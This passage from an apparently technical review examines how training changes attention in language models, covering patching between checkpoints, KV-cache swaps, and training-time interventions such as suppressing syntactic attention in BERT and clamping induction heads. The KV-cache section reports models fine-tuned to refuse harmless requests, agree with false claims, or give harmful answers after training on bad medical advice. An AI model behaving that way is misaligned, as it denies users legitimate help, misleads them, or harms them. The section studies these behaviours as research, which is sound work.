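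This is a linear estimate, so they checked it by patching the 400 highest-scoring edges. Performance fell by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random edges. The ranking therefore does identify edges that matter more than random ones, but patching random edges did so much harm that some of the larger drop is probably due to general disruption.

They then added up the edge scores in each layer and compared the totals with the change in attention. Importance was concentrated in fewer layers than attention change was. On a scale where 0 means everything is in one layer and 1 means an even spread, importance scored between 0.40 and 0.74, and attention change scored substantially higher. The layers that changed most did not necessarily have the most important edges. Li and colleagues describe the two measures as "only weakly correlated", but they give no coefficient in the text.

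A correlation coefficient for one model would be imprecise. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and with 12 points a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to differ reliably from zero. The pattern is more convincing because it recurs across models and tasks.

The comparison is also coarse for attention. A layer's importance includes its feed-forward part, so a layer can rank high for reasons unrelated to its heads. Averaging the divergence over a layer can also hide a large change in a single head. Comparing change with importance head by head would avoid both problems, and Li and colleagues already compute the divergence for each head. Their result still suggests that the most striking difference between two sets of heat maps may lie in a layer that contributes little to the task.

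### Importance for the task and importance for the change

Even a precise coefficient would not settle the mediation claim, because a component can be essential to a task without contributing to the improvement. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 80%, and three of its heads have these invented figures.

| Head | Divergence of its pattern | Points lost if someone removes the head | Points lost if someone undoes only its change |
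|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 15 | 12 |

Head A matters most for the task, but it worked the same way before fine-tuning. Head B changed most but contributes almost nothing. Most of the 20-point gain depends on the small change in head C. Li and colleagues compared quantities like those in the first two columns, but the mediation claim is about the last column.

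Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that limited the change itself. Fine-tuning on one task generally made the models worse at a very different task, and the drop tended to be larger when the two tasks shared more of their important components. When they froze the shared components and trained only the rest, performance on the second task improved in all nine combinations they report, by 2% to 84%. However, freezing any large part of a network limits how far training can move it. Freezing an equal number of unshared components would show whether it matters that the frozen components are shared.

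### Heads that appear after post-training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads that become important only after post-training, the training that follows pretraining. They studied three kinds of post-training. In distillation, a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from worked solutions. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question, rewards the correct ones, and makes better-than-average answers more likely.

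For each model, Park and colleagues used a refined form of edge attribution patching to build a circuit, a small part of the network that preserves performance on the task when they switch off all other edges. They called an attention head emergent if it was in the post-trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

After distillation, the circuit kept about two-thirds of its original heads and gained many new ones. During supervised fine-tuning, about half of the new heads had appeared by step 100, and most of them stayed. GRPO produced fewer new heads, which came and went as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which training tests heads and keeps those that increase the reward. A simpler possibility is that many heads score close to the cut-off for inclusion, so small changes move them in and out of the circuit.

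The way Park and colleagues built the circuits raises another doubt. For the post-trained model, the normal input continued with an opening typical of that model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the corrupted input used the original model's style. For the original model, they swapped the two. A head could therefore enter the post-trained model's circuit because it responds to the conversational opening, even if it plays no part in solving the problem.

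To test whether the emergent heads mattered, the researchers set the outputs of about five to ten of them to zero in two distilled models. They did the same with heads found only in the original model's circuit and with heads from a circuit for trivia questions. The scores are percentages of problems solved on two years of AIME (a mathematics competition for school students), on GPQA (difficult science questions) and on AMC (an easier mathematics competition).

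| Model and heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, original model's heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B, trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, original model's heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
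| 7B, trivia heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Park and colleagues write that removing the emergent heads "consistently degrades performance". That is true of the smaller model, but three of the larger model's four scores rose. The changes on AIME also involve only a few problems. A year of AIME has 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 that they cite as an example is a difference of one problem, and the rise from 40.0 to 53.3 is a difference of four.

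In the smaller model, removing the original model's heads lowered GPQA and AMC scores more than removing the emergent ones did. Removing the trivia heads reduced every score to zero, which looks like the general damage that zero ablation is especially likely to cause. Such damage may also explain the study's most dramatic result, in which removing about ten heads that emerged during supervised fine-tuning lowered every score sharply, often to nearly zero.

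They also scaled heads up and down in the original model instead of removing them. Multiplying the output of a group of GRPO heads by 1.3 raised the score on MATH, another set of problems, from 56 to 60. Halving the output of the same heads raised it to 63. Both edits lowered the AIME 2024 score. If these heads simply helped with MATH problems, the two edits should have moved the MATH score in opposite directions.

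Cleaner ablations would show that the later model depends on these heads. To show that the emergence of these heads caused the improvement, an experimenter has to return them to their earlier state and measure how much of the improvement disappears.

### Exchanging parts between two models

In cross-model patching, the experimenter gives two models the same text and replaces an internal value in one model (the target) with the value that the other (the source) computed at the same place. The target then completes its calculation with its own parameters.

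The exchange can go in two directions. A backward patch puts the earlier model's value into the later model and measures how much of the gain disappears. A forward patch puts the later model's value into the earlier model and measures how much of the gain appears. If *Y* is accuracy, the two results are

$$\text{share removed}=\frac{Y_{\text{after}}-Y_{\text{after, patched}}}{Y_{\text{after}}-Y_{\text{before}}},\qquad \text{share transferred}=\frac{Y_{\text{before, patched}}-Y_{\text{before}}}{Y_{\text{after}}-Y_{\text{before}}}$$

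The share of a training gain attributed to one part of a network can depend heavily on the direction of patching, for the same reason that single lesions can mislead. Suppose training changed two parts, and either change alone is enough for the new behaviour. Patching one part forward, from the trained model into the original, transfers the whole gain, while patching it backward removes none of it. If the behaviour needs both changes, patching one part forward transfers nothing, and patching it backward removes the whole gain. An experimenter who tries only one direction could therefore report 0% or 100% for the same part.

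A backward patch uses a more natural replacement than an ablation does, since the earlier model computed that value for the same text. It doesn't remove the placebo problem entirely, because the surrounding parts have changed since then and may respond badly to a value they no longer normally receive.

### Reinforcement learning and a hidden thinking mode

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, patched in both directions using Qwen3, a family of models with two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. In non-thinking mode, the software inserts an empty reasoning block (an opening and a closing marker with nothing between them), and the model goes straight to its answer.

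Zhu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO in non-thinking mode, rewarding only correct final answers to mathematics problems. They tested the models on 90 AIME problems. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43, and its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" became ten times as common. The original model already wrote like this in thinking mode, where its accuracy was 0.74. Zhu and colleagues therefore suspected that training had mostly caused the model to use its existing thinking behaviour in non-thinking mode, instead of teaching it new ways to solve problems.

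To test this, they ran the original model on the same text in both modes and found eight directions in each layer that captured the difference between its internal vectors. These directions span what they call the think subspace. While one model generated an answer, the other processed the same tokens, and Zhu and colleagues exchanged only the part of the vector *h* inside the subspace:

$$h_{\text{target}}\leftarrow h_{\text{target}}+QQ^{\top}(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{target}})$$

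The columns of *Q* are the eight directions, so the formula leaves everything outside them unchanged. It was applied at every position and after every layer except the last. Each condition used two responses per problem, and the unpatched models generated new responses for theirs.

| | Subspace from the original model | Subspace from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the original model | 0.189 | 0.300 |
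| Rest of the trained model | 0.244 | 0.411 |

Accuracy rose from 0.189 to 0.411, a gain of 0.222. The backward patch lowered accuracy from 0.411 to 0.244, removing 75% of the gain. The forward patch raised accuracy from 0.189 to 0.300, transferring 50% of it.

In Vig and colleagues' terms, the rise of 0.111 is the indirect effect through the subspace. The direct effect is the gain from training with the subspace held at its original state, which is 0.244 − 0.189 = 0.055. The two effects sum to 0.166, leaving 0.056 of the gain unexplained. This remainder appears only when the subspace and the rest of the model both come from the trained version. The backward patch removes both the remainder and the indirect effect, so it gives the larger estimate of the subspace's share. Splitting the remainder equally between the subspace and the rest of the model, as a Shapley value does, would attribute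 about 63% of the gain to the subspace.

These percentages are imprecise because each condition has only 180 responses. Treating the responses as independent gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.07 to 0.26 for the fall and 0.02 to 0.20 for the rise. The forward patch could thus have transferred between a tenth and nine-tenths of the gain, and the remainder of 0.056 could easily be due to chance. A paired analysis would probably narrow these intervals, since all conditions used the same problems. The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs, because the exchange used a single trained 8B model.

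Two comparisons by Zhu and colleagues make it unlikely that any exchange of this size would have worked as well. Exchanging eight random directions removed −3% of the gain and transferred 10%. Exchanging the eight directions in which the model's vectors vary most removed 22% and transferred 25%. The researchers had chosen the backward comparison with these high-variance directions in advance as their main test, and its result is reasonably clear (0.244 against 0.361), but the forward result is not (0.300 against 0.244).

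They found further support by enlarging the parameter changes from training. Tripling them raised accuracy to 0.72, and no enlargement took it above the thinking mode's 0.74. The models with enlarged changes also began to write the marker that closes a reasoning block, though they had never opened one. The marker typically came 91% of the way through a response, compared with 92% in thinking mode. The original model had never written it in 1,260 non-thinking responses, and the reward didn't depend on it. This is hard to explain unless training had moved the model towards its thinking mode.

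Another experiment suggests that the leak isn't the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues pushed the original model towards thinking mode by adding a fixed vector at one layer, until it used about as many expressions like "wait" as the trained model. Its accuracy was then 0.29, well short of 0.43.

They also looked for the part of the training signal that produces the shift. GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in five is correct, it gets +1.79 and each wrong answer gets −0.45. Among answers to the same question, the correct ones resembled thinking-mode text slightly more than the wrong ones. One training step with the real advantages moved the model towards thinking mode, while a step with the advantages shuffled within each group moved it slightly away. Because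 this experiment intervenes on the reward signal, it supports the training claim directly, although only for the first step.

### From the subspace to attention heads

The think subspace belongs to the residual stream, to which attention heads and feed-forward layers both add. The 75% is therefore not a share that passes through attention weights. Zhu and colleagues studied the heads separately, with a different measure of success. They averaged a model's internal vectors over fixed responses and calculated

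$$\alpha=\frac{\langle\delta,v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}}$$

where *v* is the difference between the original model's two modes, and *δ* is the difference made by training or by an edit. An *α* of 0 means no movement towards thinking mode, and 1 means movement equal to the whole difference between the modes. If *v* were (3, 4) and *δ* were (3, 0), *α* would be 9/25, or 0.36. For the trained 8B model it was 0.56.

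The empty reasoning block can influence a response only through attention, so the first experiment used attention knockout in the original model to cut the links from the response to the block's four tokens. About 90% of heads gave the block less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads in each model gave it at least 10%.

| Heads that lost their links to the block | *α*, 8B | *α*, 4B | *α*, 1.7B |
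|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| The 5% with most attention to it | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| A random 5% (average of five draws) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| The 1% with most attention to it | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| A random 1% (average of five draws) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Cutting all the links had almost the same effect as deleting the block from the prompt. Zhu and colleagues got most of that effect by cutting them in only the top 5% of heads. This is good evidence that attention to the block keeps the original model in non-thinking mode, because the edit changes the attention weights but not the values.

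The random heads are a weak control because most of them gave the block almost no attention, so the knockout removed almost nothing. Rescaling the remaining weights also changes the chosen heads much more than the random ones. One head in the 8B model gave the block 64% of its attention, so cutting those links almost triples its other weights. A stricter control would cut links of similar weight from the same heads to other tokens.

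The knockout was done on the original model, so it can't show what reinforcement learning changed. To measure that, Zhu and colleagues patched heads forward one at a time, replacing a head's output in the original model with the same head's output from the trained model. They then divided the resulting *α* by the trained model's *α*. In the 8B model, head 19 of layer 18 alone produced 44% of the shift. The head with the same number produced 37% in the 4B model, and a head in layer 19 produced 54% in the 1.7B model. They had ranked the heads on 30 texts, and the effects were similar on 60 others (44%, 37% and 56%).

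In all three models, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% that attended most to the empty block. Three heads chosen at random would include 0.1 from that group on average. Training therefore seems to have moved the model into thinking mode through the same heads that keep the original model out of it.

An effect of 44% for a head means only that changing that head, with everything else in its original state, moves the model 44% as far as training did. These effects are not shares of a fixed total. Across all the patched heads, they add up to 250% in the 8B model and to −40% in the 1.7B model, where one head had an effect of −35%.

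These head tests also measured internal vectors on recorded text, while the subspace exchange measured accuracy. Combining the two results to conclude that the head improves accuracy through the shift therefore requires an assumption. When Zhu and colleagues exchanged only the single direction that *α* is based on, they removed 22% of the accuracy gain, compared with 75% for the subspace. A head could therefore account for much of *α* but little of the improvement. Generating answers with the head patched would test this.

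The forward patch also can't show whether training changed the head's attention weights, because it moved the head's whole output, which depends on both its attention pattern and its values. Training may have reduced the head's attention to the empty block, or it may have left the attention as it was and changed the values the head reads from that block.

### Moving keys and values

While a language model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In a standard transformer, earlier positions can affect later ones only through this cache. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped the cache between models before and after fine-tuning to find out whether a new behaviour arises while the model reads the prompt or while it writes the answer.

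They fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, mostly with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones. The tasks fall into three groups:

- *conventions*, such as always answering in German, writing without capitals or refusing harmless requests
- *dispositions*, such as agreeing with false claims, or giving harmful answers in general after training on bad medical advice
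- *capabilities*, such as extracting records from text or converting Georgian spelling into phonetic symbols

Conventions mostly transferred with the cache. The original model answered in German when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly stopped answering in German when it used the original's. Dispositions also transferred to a large extent. After training on bad medical advice, one model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did so with its own cache, but it did 4.8% of the time with the fine-tuned model's cache, about two-thirds of the full effect.

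Loos and Eberle swapped caches between original and fine-tuned models. The original models generally didn't gain the fine-tuned capabilities when given the fine-tuned models' cache, apart from some of the phonetic conversion. Fine-tuned models mostly kept their capabilities when given the original models' cache. The main exceptions came when the swap covered the generated tokens as well as the prompt. In one of those tasks, 17–41% of the answers collapsed into repetition, so some of the loss there was general damage.

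Step-by-step reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. The original model reasoned step by step when given the fine-tuned model's cache, but the fine-tuned model also did so when given the original's cache. Either the fine-tuned cache or the rest of the fine-tuned model was therefore enough to produce the behaviour. The forward patch alone, which puts the fine-tuned cache into the original model, would have suggested that the behaviour depended entirely on the cache.

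Loos and Eberle then repeated the German task with different learning rates, which set how large each training step is. At their usual rate, German disappeared when the fine-tuned model used the original's cache. At ten times that rate, 64% of the answers stayed German, and at twenty times, 86% did. The finished models behaved much the same, but training had produced the behaviour through different mechanisms. The share of an effect that passes through attention to the prompt therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the behaviour, so an auditor can't assume that a share measured in one model holds for another.

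When Loos and Eberle extended the patch token by token, a few positions accounted for most of the effect, mainly in the standard system prompt and in the formatting around the user's message, including the last token before the answer. These tokens were identical in all the training examples, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning stores the new behaviour there. If so, the content at these positions can change while the attention they receive stays the same, and an attention heat map would not show the change.

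Their exchange can't show whether that happened, because they moved both the keys, which help set the attention weights, and the values, which carry the content. They cite Lin and colleagues (2026), who reused a cache between an original model and its instruction-tuned version and found that values mattered more than keys. The patched model's attention weights also differ from either model's own, because they combine one model's queries with the other's keys.

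### Moving only the attention pattern

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved only attention weights. They studied Pythia, a family of small language models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. For a given prompt, they found the first checkpoint at which the correct next token was the most probable, and compared it with the checkpoint before. That token's probability usually jumped between the two.

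Researchers ran the later of two model checkpoints on a prompt and recorded one head's attention pattern *S′*. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replacing that head's pattern *S* with *S′* but keeping the earlier checkpoint's values *V*. This changed the head's output from *SV* to *S′V*.

This differs from moving the whole output. Suppose training changes the head's weights on the values 10, 20 and 30 from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and also lowers the first value from 10 to 5.

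| | Earlier values | Later values |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pattern | 14.2 | 10.9 |
| Later pattern | 12.0 | 7.8 |

A whole-output patch like the one in the Qwen3 study would change the output from 14.2 to 7.8. Moving only the attention pattern changes it to 12.0, and this change of 2.2 is due to the attention weights alone.

Baherwani and colleagues ranked the heads by how much their patterns raised the probability of the correct token. Moving the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the jump. Moving fewer recovered less, so the ability depended on several patterns. In a task on copying a repeated sequence, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. In a sentence where the model had to work out who receives an object, one head had shifted its attention from the wrong name to the right one.

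This is the most direct evidence among these studies for a mediation claim about attention weights. Training gave the models a new ability, and the new patterns produced much of it in a network that otherwise lacked it. Some features of the experiment limit the conclusion:

- Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by their effect on a prompt and then reported the combined effect on the same prompt, which tends to exaggerate it.
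- Many of the heads with the largest effects were turning into attention sinks. Baherwani and colleagues discarded every head whose weight on the first token rose at all positions, so the impression that readable patterns explain the new ability comes partly from this filter.
- They moved patterns only forward. Putting the earlier patterns into the later checkpoint would show whether the ability depends on them.
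- The models had at most 410 million parameters, and the tasks were simple.

The chosen heads also varied with the prompt. When different prompts were used for the same copying task, an average of 23% of the heads in the combined sets of 16 were shared, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In one training run, the overlap was only 7%.

The same edit would fill the gap in the Qwen3 study. An experimenter could give head 19 of layer 18 the trained model's attention pattern, keep its original values, and measure *α* and accuracy. If the pattern alone had little effect, the 44% would have to come from the changed values, or from the changes to values and pattern together.

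### Chance differences between runs

Baherwani and colleagues studied ten training runs for each size of Pythia, identical except for the random seed. At the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned the repetition task, but at different points in training. At smaller sizes, some runs never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and the attention patterns needed for the task appeared along with the ability.

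Comparing a single pair of models is particularly unreliable for abilities that appear suddenly. If 70% of runs have acquired an ability by a certain step, two runs with the same recipe will differ in whether they have it 42% of the time. Their heat maps will then differ in a way that is easy to interpret, with a clear copying pattern in one and a blur in the other. If the two runs also had different rewards, an engineer could easily attribute the difference to the reward.

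Patching wouldn't reveal this mistake. Moving the pattern from the model with the ability to the model without it may well transfer the ability, because the pattern does produce the behaviour. Showing that the reward led to the pattern still requires several runs with each reward. A difference at step 20,000 may also disappear by step 40,000, once the slower model has learned the same pattern. Comparing runs at several checkpoints would show whether the reward changes what a model learns or only when it learns it.

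## Intervening on attention during training

Removing an attention head from a finished model can't show whether the model needed that head to learn. A head might be essential while later layers learn to use its output, then become unnecessary once another head can do the same job. Conversely, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes a pattern that has lost its function, like the human tailbone, but is so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still does damage.

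To find out whether learning depends on an attention pattern, an experimenter has to block or supply the pattern while the model trains. The model can adapt to this change because its other parameters are still being updated, unlike those of a model that has a head removed after training. If an ability fails to develop with the pattern blocked, no substitute for the pattern developed under that training setup. If the ability develops anyway, the pattern wasn't necessary, though an ordinary training run may still have relied on it.

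Engineers could retrain the penalised driving agent while holding its attention weights on cars at the plain agent's level. If the gap to the car ahead still grew, that would show that the penalty can lengthen the gap without the heavier weights. But the original penalised agent might still have used them, and only swapping attention patterns between the finished agents would test that.

### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

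BERT learns by predicting words hidden in a text. During training, some attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a noun and its adjective. Chen and colleagues measured this syntactic attention by taking the best head for each relation, using its heaviest attention weights to guess which word each word depends on, and counting the correct guesses.

In ordinary training, the score jumped at about the same point in every run, at the start of a steep drop in prediction loss between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the models improved sharply on BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model passes an item if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability.

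The order of events suggests that syntactic attention makes the grammatical ability possible. But when Chen and colleagues compared 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their seed, those with more syntactic attention were not reliably better at grammar or at predicting words. (The published *R*² values, −2,821 and −317, can't be squared correlations, so they don't show how weak the relationship was.)

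They therefore added a term to the training loss that penalises or rewards syntactic attention:

$$L=L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\gamma_{ij},\qquad \gamma_{ij}=\max_{h,\ell}\alpha^{(h,\ell)}_{ij}+\max_{h,\ell}\alpha^{(h,\ell)}_{ji}$$

The sum covers every pair of words that a grammar parser had linked. For each pair, *γ* adds the largest attention weight from the first word to the second, across all heads and layers, to the largest from the second to the first. A positive *λ* suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. If the largest weights between "ugly" and "nests" are 0.6 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, *γ* is 1.1. With *λ* at 0.001, 400 such pairs would add 0.44 to the loss, about a quarter of the ordinary model's prediction loss after 100,000 steps.

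| Syntactic attention during training | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Language understanding (GLUE) | Grammar (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

After 100,000 training steps, suppressing syntactic attention lowered BERT's average BLiMP score over three seeds from 0.74 to 0.67. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical abilities to develop, though they add that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of them. Guessing would score 0.50, so the suppressed models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing. The drop is also only about twice its standard error. Syntactic attention seems to help BERT learn grammar, but these results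 don't show that it is necessary.

Promoting syntactic attention made the models much worse overall and no better at grammar. Someone comparing their heat maps with those of ordinary models might well have expected the opposite. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention only has to reach some threshold for grammar to improve. If all ordinary runs pass that threshold, this would also explain why differences between seeds didn't predict grammar scores.

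The loss term may have affected more than syntactic attention. Grammatically linked words tend to be close together, so penalising attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words in general. In the suppressed models, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention, and the models seemed to rely more on distant context. Penalising attention between unlinked words at the same distances would be a useful control.

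Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something closely associated with syntactic attention. But they report that grammar consistently improved after syntactic attention appeared, even when they changed its timing.

### Ending the suppression at different times

Chen and colleagues also suppressed syntactic attention temporarily, then set *λ* to zero. After 3,000 steps of suppression, syntactic attention appeared earlier and jumped higher than in ordinary training, and the final loss was slightly lower (1.75 against 1.77). But they had picked 3,000 steps because it gave the best loss at that point, which makes a small apparent gain more likely. The advantage was also no longer significant after longer training.

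Longer suppression had more serious effects. At around 6,000 steps, the suppressed models had their own sudden improvement, apparently as they learned to use distant context. Ending the suppression during this change produced the worst models on every measure. Ending it later did less damage, but the jump in syntactic attention never occurred. The pattern was the same when every model had 50,000 steps to recover, so lack of time doesn't explain it.

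The lasting effect of changing the objective can depend on when the change happens. If engineers train one agent with a collision penalty from the start and add the penalty halfway through training another, the two could end up with different attention patterns even though their final rewards are identical.

### Making induction heads easier to form

An experimenter can also change the network's design to make a pattern easier to learn. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, did this with induction heads, which help a model copy from earlier text. A standard transformer needs two layers to form them. A head in an earlier layer passes information about each token to the next position, and the induction head then attends to a position whose previous token matches the current one.

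Olsson and colleagues gave each head *h* a trainable number *a<sub>h</sub>* that mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before:

$$\tilde k_j=\sigma(a_h)\,k_j+\bigl(1-\sigma(a_h)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

The function *σ* keeps the mixing share between 0 and 1. If the share is 0.3, each key is 30% its own and 70% its neighbour's. A single layer can then find the position that follows an earlier occurrence of the current token.

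"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests whether induction heads cause in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. It measures this ability as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. In ordinary models with two or more layers, the drop grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, just as induction heads formed. Ordinary one-layer models never showed this change. Mixing each token's attention key with the previous token's key made the change appear in one-layer models and happen earlier in deeper ones.

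This intervention is better evidence than the coincidence in timing. Olsson and colleagues worried that the abrupt change might mark the moment when a model learns to combine layers, which would help many mechanisms besides induction heads. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so learning to combine them can't be the full explanation. However, mixed keys would also help any other mechanism that depends on the previous token. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

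### Clamping activations throughout training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, developed clamping, an artificial counterpart to optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control chosen neurons with light. They fixed chosen values inside the network at every training step, usually to what a perfect version of that part of the network would compute, while the rest of the network learned.

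Their network had two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. Its input was two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a random label, and then another picture of one of the two characters. The task was to give that character's label. For a while, accuracy stayed at about 50% because the network was guessing between the two labels. Then it rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer.

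Removing any one second-layer head from the finished network lowered accuracy by about 1% at most. Singh and colleagues then trained new networks with only one second-layer head switched on. Each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, but more slowly than all eight together. The additional heads therefore sped up learning, even though most looked unnecessary in the finished network. Removing heads after training couldn't reveal this effect.

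To see what slowed learning, Singh and colleagues took the version with a single induction head and supplied different parts of the solution from the start of training.

| What they supplied | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| A perfect attention pattern for a head that attends to the previous token | Much the same |
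| The first layer's whole contribution | A plateau, then a change lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Perfect copying of the chosen label to the output | A short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| A perfect attention pattern for the induction head | Smoothly, with no plateau |

Researchers often track attention to the previous token as a sign that induction heads are forming, but supplying that pattern to the network during training made little difference. Supplying the induction head's pattern made the task much easier, because the network no longer had to learn to find the right label, only to copy it.

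Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts interact: passing information from the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label. They illustrate the plateau with a toy model that multiplies three learned quantities, to show why each part learns slowly until the others work. Suppose the product should be 1 and each quantity starts at 0.1. The signal for improving the first is (1 − 0.001) × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.01. If the other two are already 1, the signal is (1 − 0.1) × 1 × 1, or 0.9, about 90 times as strong.

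The cause of the delay depended on the training data. More kinds of character delayed the induction heads by slowing only the learning of matching, and more labels delayed them by slowing only the learning of copying. Two models may therefore acquire the same attention pattern late for different reasons, and one of these, slow learning of copying, has little to do with choosing where to attend.

Singh and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute. They inserted a perfect attention pattern into each saved checkpoint from an ordinary run and measured the loss. The results suggested that the network learned copying in a sudden jump, whereas clamping showed that it learns copying smoothly when the other parts already work. In an ordinary run, progress on copying depends on progress on the other parts, and inserting a pattern into a checkpoint doesn't change how that checkpoint was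 trained. Singh and colleagues therefore regard measurements on checkpoints as correlational evidence about learning, even when each measurement involves an intervention.

The effect of clamping parameters can also depend on the random seed. When Singh and colleagues fixed a network's first-layer parameters to those of a fully trained network, the second layer learned much faster if both networks had started from the same seed. Networks with different seeds apparently store the same information in different directions, so Singh and colleagues clamped the activations instead.

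### Experiments since 2025

Baherwani and colleagues, whose experiments exchanging attention patterns between checkpoints were discussed earlier, also intervened during training. On two synthetic tasks, they raised the attention scores in every head to favour a pattern they knew to be correct. In one setting, the model learned the task in fewer than 1,000 steps, whereas without the intervention it had made almost no progress after 10,000. Finding the right pattern was evidently the main obstacle. For most real tasks, though, nobody knows the correct pattern in advance.

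Input length also affects when induction heads emerge. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a minimal model and proved that its training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of its parameter space. In their experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head. The time to emergence grows with the square of the input length, so an induction head takes about four times as long to emerge when the length doubles. Two models could therefore differ in their attention at a given training step because one trained on longer texts.

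Other researchers have changed the training loss or the data. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes an experiment on a model with 3 million parameters, where giving some tokens more weight in the loss could speed up, delay or prevent induction heads. The paper itself masks parts of the loss to discourage copying throughout training, in models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. This makes the method practical for larger models, but the mask doesn't act on attention directly, so it may also change other things the model learns. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) favours changing only the data, with equal computing budgets, over changing the objective or the architecture.

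*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared a standard model with models that gain layers during training and models that reuse the same layers several times. Removing a large enough share of induction heads hurt both of these types more than it hurt the standard model. The heads were removed after training, so the results don't show whether the models needed them to learn.

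### Training attention on human labels

Adding a term to the loss can also make attention resemble human explanations. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained recurrent networks to judge how one party in a sentence feels about another, or whether one helps or harms the other. Human annotators had marked the words that expressed the relation. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the word "hurt" expresses the relation between socialized medicine and Medicare.

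Zhong and colleagues spread a target attention of 1 evenly over the marked words and added a penalty for departing from it:

$$L=L_{\text{classification}}+0.3\sum_i A_i\ln\frac{A_i}{\hat A_i}$$

Here *A<sub>i</sub>* is the target for word *i* and *Â<sub>i</sub>* is the model's attention weight. If "hurt" is the only marked word, raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the sum from 2.30 to 0.22.

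On MPQA, a collection of opinions in news text, this made the attention more convincing to people. Crowd workers preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of about 700 comparisons and the ordinary attention in 18.0%, with no preference in the rest. The trained models also classified 68.7% of known relations correctly, compared with 62.4% for models with ordinary attention.

To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked one word at a time and found the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. If the trained attention on MPQA were faithful, this word should have ranked near the top by attention. On average, it ranked about 17th, and the words above it held 69% of the attention, compared with about 50% for a random order.

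A training objective can therefore move attention onto the words people regard as reasons without making those words affect the output most. The gain in accuracy doesn't show otherwise, because the penalty also changed the recurrent network that produces the word vectors, and the improvement may have come from those vectors instead of the attention weights.

Training on human labels did work on GFBF, a smaller collection about helping and harming. When the model's answer was correct, the most influential word rose from an average rank of about 8.5 to 2.0. Training on 100 annotated examples produced nearly all of this improvement. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 88.7%.

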